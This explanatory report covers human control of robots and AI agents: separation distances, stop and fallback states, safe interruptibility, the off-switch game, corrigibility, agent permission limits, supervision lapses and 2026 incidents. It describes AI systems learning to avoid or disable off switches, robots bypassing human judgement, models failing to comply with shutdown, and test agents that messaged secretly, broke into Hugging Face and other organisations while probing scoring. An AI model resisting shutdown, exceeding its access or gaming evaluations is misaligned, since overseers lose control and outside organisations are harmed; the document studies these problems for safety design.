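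### How much distance a robot needs

There are two main ways to let a robot work near people without a fence. One is to allow contact but limit the robot's force so that a collision doesn't injure anyone. The other is to prevent contact, which means that the robot must stop before anyone walking towards it can touch it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how the 2025 edition absorbed an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, including its formula for the distance needed to prevent contact:

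S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person who walks towards it at 1.6. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used that walking speed for a robot arm that takes 0.15 seconds to react and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. At that rate, it needs 0.4 seconds to brake. With their allowance for C and two invented measurement errors, the terms are:

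- Sh, how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes: 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) = 0.88 m
- Sr, how far the robot moves before it starts to brake: 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.15 m
- Ss, how far it moves while braking: 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m
- C, how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it: 0.25 m
- Zd, the possible error in the person's measured position: 0.10 m
- Zr, the possible error in the robot's own position: 0.02 m

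The total is 1.60 metres, and the person's own walking accounts for more than half of it. If wear halved the strength of the brakes, the total would rise to 2.44 metres, because the robot would take longer to stop and the person would keep walking during that time. The 2025 edition also adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance.

A slower robot needs less room. At half a metre per second, the same arm needs about 1.06 metres, so it can keep working as a person approaches if it slows down in time. In the factory cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) examines, a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when they enter the protective field.

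The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about people are. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed that a person would approach at 0.8 metres per second and the robot at 0.3, and calculated a distance of only 0.35 metres. Someone lunging for a falling part could easily move faster than the assumed 0.8 metres per second.

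Stopping also slows production, which costs money. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added 11% to production time. The delay can be far greater when people are constantly nearby. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm that could only slow down along its planned path, and it completed 41 laps in 15,000 seconds. An arm that could swerve around the person completed 994, but it strayed from its path, which creates a risk of hitting something else. Such delays give a factory a reason to weaken the protection.

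The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. Hartmann and colleagues note that it excludes service robots that deal with the public, so a delivery robot on a pavement doesn't have to follow this formula, even though the people around it have had no training.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is nearly always the safest choice for a robot arm bolted to the floor. When Parma and colleagues' software can't find a safe movement, it makes the arm brake as hard as it can. But a humanoid robot that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button.

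Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, worked on this problem at Siemens with a small humanoid that carries cubes between two stations. If someone breaks the light curtain, a safety computer wirelessly commands the robot to stop walking and stand still. The robot also does this if it loses the connection. The researchers could use certified parts for every step up to sending the command, but they couldn't certify the robot's response, because standing still depends on the same balancing software as walking. If that software has failed, the command to stand still won't work.

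A car on a motorway has a similar problem. Yampolskiy's car stopped there because a passenger told it to, but a failed sensor could have the same result. Engineers therefore design a fallback state, the safest condition the machine can still reach when it can't carry on as normal. The car industry usually calls this a "minimal risk condition". If the car has lost one camera, it may be able to drive slowly to the next exit. If it has lost most of its sensors, it might reach the hard shoulder. If its steering is failing, stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on could be the least bad option.

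The fallback needs equipment that still works when the main system fails. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that a planner and a safety monitor may both accept a dangerous movement if they rely on the same faulty estimate of where things are. Similarly, two cameras that share a power supply will both stop working if it fails.

A fallback can also be the wrong response. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most faults, but not when a person is under the car. Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would stay stopped after such a collision.

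A stop command should therefore usually mean "go to the fallback state". This gives the machine some freedom in how it carries out the command, which makes the person's control less direct. A second command that cuts the power may still be worth keeping in case the fallback goes wrong. For example, someone might reasonably prefer that a humanoid robot fall over rather than keep walking towards her.

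### Why training can teach a system to avoid interruption

A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being stopped, a possibility that factory rules don't account for. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. If an interruption reduces its reward, training can favour actions that make interruptions less likely.

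*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it inside. Suppose carrying earns 10 points a day and sorting earns 6, and it rains on half of all days. With the interruptions, carrying earns an average of only 5 points a day, so the robot learns to sort boxes even on dry days, which nobody intended.

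The warehouse robot could learn something worse if it could disable the switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a simple computer test with a button that turns off the interruption. If the robot lost one point for pressing such a button, it would earn 9 points every day by pressing it and then carrying boxes. Conversely, a system that expects to lose points from now on does better by getting itself switched off, if being off counts as zero.

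Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's action and choosing a learning method that disregards it. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate after each step as if the robot will take the best available action next. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action the robot actually took next, even if a person forced it. Sarsa's estimate for carrying boxes therefore falls to 5 points, while Q-learning's stays at 10, so a robot using Q-learning goes outside each morning and lets the person bring it back in when it rains.

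Under the formal definition given in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a system is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. To do this, it must try everything often enough. If a person always interrupted a robot at the door, for example, it could never learn what carrying boxes is worth. In the formal version, the system therefore obeys interruptions only some of the time at first, and the probability of obeying rises towards 1. Ignoring some interruptions is fine in a simulation but much less so for a heavy robot near people.

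The remedy also doesn't fit every system. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible unless modified. Companies commonly use such methods to train language models. More importantly, the remedy only prevents a system from learning a bad habit from past interruptions. A system that can plan might still work out that being off would stop it from finishing its task. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system can reach this conclusion without a survival instinct, as long as it has a goal and knows about the switch.

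### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a planning robot would have a reason to leave its switch alone. Their robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action that would be worth U to her, where U is negative if the action would harm her. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

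- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the robot doesn't ask, it can compare only averages. Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching itself off is worth 0. The better of the two is max(E[U], 0). If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. The result is then max(U, 0) in each case, with an average of E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring to her is the difference:

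gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. The robot then has a reason to keep its off switch working, since the human will use it only when the robot would have made a mistake.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to the human is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human blocks the action if it is harmful. The gain of 4 equals the expected harm that the human prevents.

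Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate of e, she allows the good action with a probability of 1 − e and the harmful one with a probability of e:

value of deferring = 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e

This is greater than 4 only if e is less than one third.

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 |
| 33.3% | 4 | 4 |
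| 50% | 2 | 4 |

A person with an error rate of 50% is no more reliable than a coin toss, and a robot that cares only about her welfare would do better to ignore her.

### Human error and overconfident robots

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own, and say it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. They use a simple formula in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, rather than a single error rate. With one setting of that formula, a person would allow the +10 action 88% of the time and the −20 action only 2%. The formula seems right for familiar dangers, but people may judge worst in situations they have never seen, which could be the ones where the off switch matters most.

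Letting the robot decide whether someone is competent is also risky, because it might treat a sensible adult like the toddler. Designers can avoid this by deciding in advance who gets a switch and making the robot obey that person however it assesses her judgement. They would lose some value when she is wrong, but they wouldn't have to trust the robot's assessment of her.

The robot's confidence in itself causes a similar problem. If it puts the chance that the action is good at 98%, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring to a faultless human is worth 9.8. It should then defer only to someone who errs less than about 4% of the time. If the true chance is still 80%, acting is worth 4, while deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 6.8. The robot would bypass that person anyway because it calculates correctly from a wrong probability. In the extreme case of a robot that is certain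 of its objective, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is best only if the human never makes mistakes.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that developers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. In his view, preferences reside in people, so a machine should remain uncertain about them and treat people's actions, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of this by proving that, when humans reason imperfectly, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

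However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is less sure of its owner's preferences than it should be becomes less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from. This uncertainty may also fade, since a robot that learns about its owner for years should become more confident. If it can learn about her preferences in other ways, it might disable the off switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

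The basic game also ignores the burden of interrupting the human. In the example with a faultless human, deferring is worth 4 more than acting, so it makes sense as long as the burden on her is less than 4. Deferring is therefore likely to make sense before major surgery, but not when the robot is choosing a mug.

### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows what can change when she doesn't. In its example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

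| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without describing the code, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running it would give her −1 on average, while a person with version 2.0 should agree, because her average is +2. This plan averages 1 overall. The assistant can do better by running the code for 1.0 without asking, since at worst nothing happens, and asking only about the code for 2.0. The four outcomes are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. The best plan therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals.

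The obvious solution is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. She can then allow the code only when it matches her computer, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it can tell the human everything it has observed. This is a good argument for explanations, but only if they are complete. They also find cases in which the assistant's best plan is to bypass the human more often when she has a little more information, or when the two can exchange a short message. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a one-line summary to an approval request gives the human more control.

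### Harmful orders

A machine that accepts every correction will also accept corrections from someone who wants to hurt people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so a system can do one without the other. Russell adds that a determined villain could remove the safety features and release a badly designed system.

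An order to stop is usually less dangerous than an order to do something. A malicious person can usually do no worse than make a robot useless for a while if it stops for everyone, but she can use it as a weapon if it also goes wherever anyone tells it to. Designers could let anyone send the robot to its fallback state, accept other orders only from certain people, and let the robot refuse some of those too, as Briggs and Scheutz's robot did at the edge of the table. An owner could still give a harmful order that the rules don't forbid, and the off switch can't solve that problem because the owner controls it.

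### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is the property of a system that accepts correction or shutdown and doesn't work against it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system should:

- tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
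- preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

It is hard to write a goal that makes a system let people shut it down, let alone override or correct it. Suppose a system expects 10 points for finishing its task. If shutdown earns it 8, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown earns it 12, it has a reason to make someone press the button, perhaps by misbehaving. Setting the shutdown reward to exactly 10 removes both motives, but it also leaves the system with no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

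Several recent proposals try to remove a system's reason to resist being shut down or corrected. Elliott Thornley suggests a system that compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer a good hour to a bad hour and a good day to a bad day, but have no preference between an hour and a day, so it would have no reason to give anything up to run for longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can make the system perform worse, and that the system might plan as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even if the chance is tiny. It proposes changing the system's goal instead. When the system accepts an update, it gets the reward it predicted it would have earned if someone had prevented the update without any loss to the system, so it gains nothing by resisting.

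*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks a small set of safety values, including deference to people and keeping the off switch within their reach, above the system's task. No amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. The paper proves that the risk of a violation stays limited even if the system learns these values slightly wrong, can't observe everything and creates further agents. The guarantee assumes that people remain reasonably vigilant.

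*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions the usual requirement that a system should never cause people to ask for its shutdown. If the system's actions would lead to a catastrophe, it should arguably encourage people to turn it off. This seems sensible, although a designer would need to distinguish a system that warns people honestly from one that provokes them in order to be shut down.

The main weakness of these proposals is that developers can't write a goal directly into a large learned model. They train it on examples and rewards, and what it learns may differ from what they intended. A proof about a system with a certain goal applies to a real model only if training gave the model that goal, and nobody has a reliable way to check that. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites research finding that some current models sometimes fail to comply with shutdown.

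### Limiting what a software agent can do

For now, the more dependable controls are outside the model. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* argues this for robots. Penalising a robot during training for moving too close to people makes it do so less often, but a separate program that checks and corrects every movement can prevent unsafe movements entirely, as long as its information is accurate. The same approach works for AI agents that use software.

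Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads suppliers' emails, files their invoices and pays them. The firm could instruct it never to pay a stranger, but the agent might misread the instruction, or a fraudulent email might cause it to make an exception. It is safer to give the agent a payment account that can send at most £200 at a time, and only to suppliers on a list that the agent can't edit. The bank's computer then rejects any other payment the agent attempts. Computer scientists call this the principle of least privilege, which means a program should have only the access it needs for its job. But a useful agent often needs a lot of access, and every restriction will sooner or later block something legitimate.

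The agent can ask an employee before making larger payments. The off-switch game helps to decide when asking is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent is wrong to delete a folder, and that losing the folder would cost £5,000. The expected loss is £100. If the employee catches nine out of ten mistakes, asking her saves £90 on average and takes a minute of her time. If the agent is renaming a file, with the same chance of being wrong but a loss of only £1, the expected loss is 2p and the agent shouldn't interrupt her. Asking about everything would also make her approvals less useful, since someone who gets 200 requests a day is likely to stop reading them.

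She also has to see what she is approving. The agent may describe a step as "removing duplicates" when its command would delete the whole folder, so the software should list the files it would delete instead of relying on the agent's summary. But the list can go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that finds a corridor clear and sets off just after someone has walked in. Similarly, a colleague might save a new contract in the folder between the approval and the deletion. An approval should therefore cover only the files on the list and expire after a few minutes.

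Being able to undo an agent's actions makes many of these approvals unnecessary. The firm can keep deleted files for 30 days, save earlier versions of documents, and hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. In the example with U, suppose that undo reduces the loss from 20 to 2. Acting at once is then worth 7.6, and deferring to a faultless human is worth 8. Deferring is worthwhile only if the human errs less than about 5% of the time, so the agent might as well carry on and let her reverse its mistakes. But she has to notice a mistaken deletion within the 30 days, and the agent mustn't be able to delete the saved copies permanently. Approval is most valuable for steps that can't be undone, such as sending a customer's medical records to the wrong person.

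Finally, someone needs to be able to halt the agent. Closing its window may not be enough, because it may have started other agents, scheduled tasks for the following night or left payments in a queue. The firm can keep a register of every copy and let only registered copies use its tools. It can also issue passwords that expire every five minutes unless a central system renews them. An administrator who stops the renewals then cuts off every copy within five minutes, including any she doesn't know about. This resembles the humanoid that stands still when it loses its wireless connection, and it has the same drawback, because a fault in the central system would stop every agent at once.

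Like the car, the agent needs a fallback state. If it stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, someone may pay the invoice again. Banks and databases prevent this by grouping such steps so that either all of them happen or none do. Revoking the agent's passwords won't stop a payment that is already in the bank's queue, so the administrator needs a separate way to cancel it. The firm can test these measures by halting the agent on a quiet Sunday and checking whether any payments still go out on Monday.

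## Growing autonomy: what happens to supervision

A stop button or an approval request helps only while somebody is attentive. The more a machine does by itself, the less reason people have to watch it and the less practice they get at doing its job. Factories and airlines have struggled with this problem for decades, and it now affects people who use AI agents too.

### Which parts of a job the machine does

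Machines described as "autonomous" can share work with people in very different ways. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. When a delivery robot meets a pram, its camera records the scene, its software recognises the pram and decides to wait, and its motors hold it still. The maker could instead automate the first two functions and leave the decision to an employee, whose screen would show "pram ahead" and let her choose between waiting and reversing.

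A machine can also take over each function to a different degree. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out only if a person approves. At level 6, it tells her what it will do in time for her to stop it, and at level 7 it tells her only after it has acted. She can prevent the action at either level 5 or level 6, but if she doesn't respond, the computer waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

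In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) measure a person's involvement and a robot's separately. They question the idea, suggested by a single scale, that a person loses whatever control a machine gains. A robot vacuum cleaner needs almost nothing from its owner, while a swarm of drones can need a lot from its operator even though the drones do a lot themselves. In practice, people often do less as robots do more, because they usually buy autonomous machines to save themselves work.

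### Grading AI agents by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by how much is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
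| 3 | Consultant | Leads, but asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approve or refuse, supply passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Read the log, press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues imagine asking the same agent, at every level of autonomy, to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user finds reports and the agent summarises the ones she picks. At level 4, the agent chooses its own sources and data, and consults her when it needs a password or confirmation of the report's format. The agent's abilities are the same throughout, so they argue that developers choose how much autonomy to give it, and that high autonomy is not an inevitable result of better AI. That seems right, but better AI makes high autonomy more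 tempting, because few people will want to approve every step of an agent that is nearly always correct.

The names of the levels can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an older one based on the agent's role. Both have a "consultant" level. In the older scale the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it, but in the newer one the person is the consultant and the AI leads. This matters if companies govern agents more strictly at higher levels, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) proposes.

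The scale also describes what a design allows, which may differ from what the user does. A user at level 4 who approves every request without reading it is in effect an observer.

### Lapses of attention

Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable. They then ask a person to watch for rare failures, which people are particularly bad at. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect the failures instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

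People miss more of an automatic system's failures when its reliability is constant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. People whose system varied in reliability detected 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for those whose system's reliability was constant. But it would be odd to make a machine erratic to keep its supervisor alert, and Bainbridge warns that operators would stop trusting a system with an artificially raised failure rate.

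Even people looking at the right evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight with gauges the students knew to be accurate (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Some also had an automated aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

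The evidence on drivers is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, since only some studies showed that drivers look away from the road much more when the automation is on. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers of automated cars were less aware of the situation than manual drivers if they were also doing something else. Automation may therefore affect attention more by giving people the chance to do other things than by weakening it directly.

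### Fading skills

Skills also deteriorate without practice. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct herself. Bainbridge notes that after years of watching a computer do this, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. She will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a supervisor who has to act suddenly has no time to do this.

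The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the work by hand, but later supervisors may never have done it themselves. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene.

There is some evidence that doctors' skills fade after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

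A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments to examine the overall trade-off. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1. Tau is positive if a measure tends to rise with automation and negative if it tends to fall.

| Measure | Overall tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after it fails | −0.34 |
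| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |

More automation therefore went with better results in normal operation but worse results when something went wrong. Tau measures only how consistent these patterns are, so the table doesn't show how much worse the results were. The harm seemed most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information, so the employee whose screen shows "pram ahead" should be better prepared to take over than a colleague whose robot decides for itself. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result. When a computer found and identified targets but pilots still controlled the weapon's release, the pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation.

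These findings may not carry over to real control rooms. Some of the 18 experiments found no trade-off, and others found that a medium level of automation worked best. In a response to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe how operators behave in complex workplaces, and note a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and what people observe there. Nuclear plant operators have colleagues, procedures and years of training that students in a laboratory lack.

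### Routine approval

Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check the requests, because it doesn't show which ones they refuse. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, two of which are harmful. A careful user who refuses only those two approves 99%, while a careless user who refuses 14 at random approves 93% and has only a 7% chance of catching each harmful request.

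Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from beginners. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let its agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. This could well be better supervision, since an interruption shows that the user was paying attention. However, the data don't show how many mistakes users missed, and Anthropic, which published them, sells the agent.

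The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions are useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they don't catch mistakes it makes with confidence.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces many human approvals with a second model that checks the agent's actions. In the company's test on real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the checker missed 17%. It may still do better than someone who has stopped reading the approval requests, but probably not than someone who reads them carefully.

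### Machines that are too fast to follow

Bainbridge points out that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them. The person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, which is difficult if a firm bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. One remedy is to make the computer decide at a speed and by a method that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

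On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using software that it had installed incorrectly. According to an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2013), the software made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff had the authority to intervene, but they didn't understand the fault quickly enough to do so effectively. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the servers on which it was working correctly, which made things worse.

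### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists estimate how many robots a person can handle with a formula called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich set out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003):

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If a delivery robot can work for 10 minutes by itself and then needs 2 minutes of help, one employee can supervise 10 / 2 + 1 = 6 such robots, a number called the fan-out. After helping the first robot, she has 10 minutes to help the other five before it needs her again.

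This leaves her no time to spare. If she needs another minute to work out what is happening around each robot, the fan-out falls to 10 / 3 + 1 = 4.3, so she can handle only four. The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If all six stop at once, the last one waits 10 minutes before she gets to it. Waymo's remote staff had this problem on a larger scale when the power failed in San Francisco.

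Greater autonomy quickly raises the number of robots one person can supervise, known as the fan-out. If each robot works for 58 minutes between two-minute interruptions, the fan-out is 30. A supervisor with 30 robots is as busy as before, but she now sees each one for only two minutes an hour and knows little about a robot when it needs her help.

Checking an AI agent's work can take longer than the work itself. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and produces a program that takes an hour to review properly. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 30 / 60 + 1 = 1.5, so one person can't keep up with two agents. If that person skims each program for five minutes instead, the fan-out is 7. A firm can therefore have each employee run seven agents by cutting the time spent on review.

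### The Tempe crash

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crossing. The car had approached at about 44 miles per hour with a safety driver on board, whose job was to watch the road. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car did.

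| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser sensor, detects her. The system classifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 | The system classifies her as unknown again and plans to steer around her. |
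| 1.2 | The system recognises that it can't steer around her, and a one-second delay begins. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The car begins to slow down and sounds an alert. |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car first detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away. But every time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

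Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. During that second, the system held back its braking while it checked the danger, and the driver could take over. It didn't warn her until the second was up, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash.

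The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking at it. She looked up roughly a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent drivers from becoming inattentive when supervising a reliable machine. The company had recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked the recordings of its drivers.

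The driver was unusually careless, but a design that depends on somebody watching an uneventful road for hours was always likely to fail with some drivers. The car's system had also been detecting an obstacle for more than five seconds without alerting her.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

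The second figure is very uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's January data showed the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though the agent may finish them much sooner. The agent will also fail half of the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can safely work alone for 16 hours. Somebody has to check which tasks failed, and this review may take a long time, which reduces the fan-out even as the agents improve.

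People don't yet leave agents alone for nearly that long. In Anthropic's usage data, the median stretch of work by its programming agent lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

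At ten seconds per item, a person would need more than 190 hours to read what the agents exchanged. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks.

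Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The company stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

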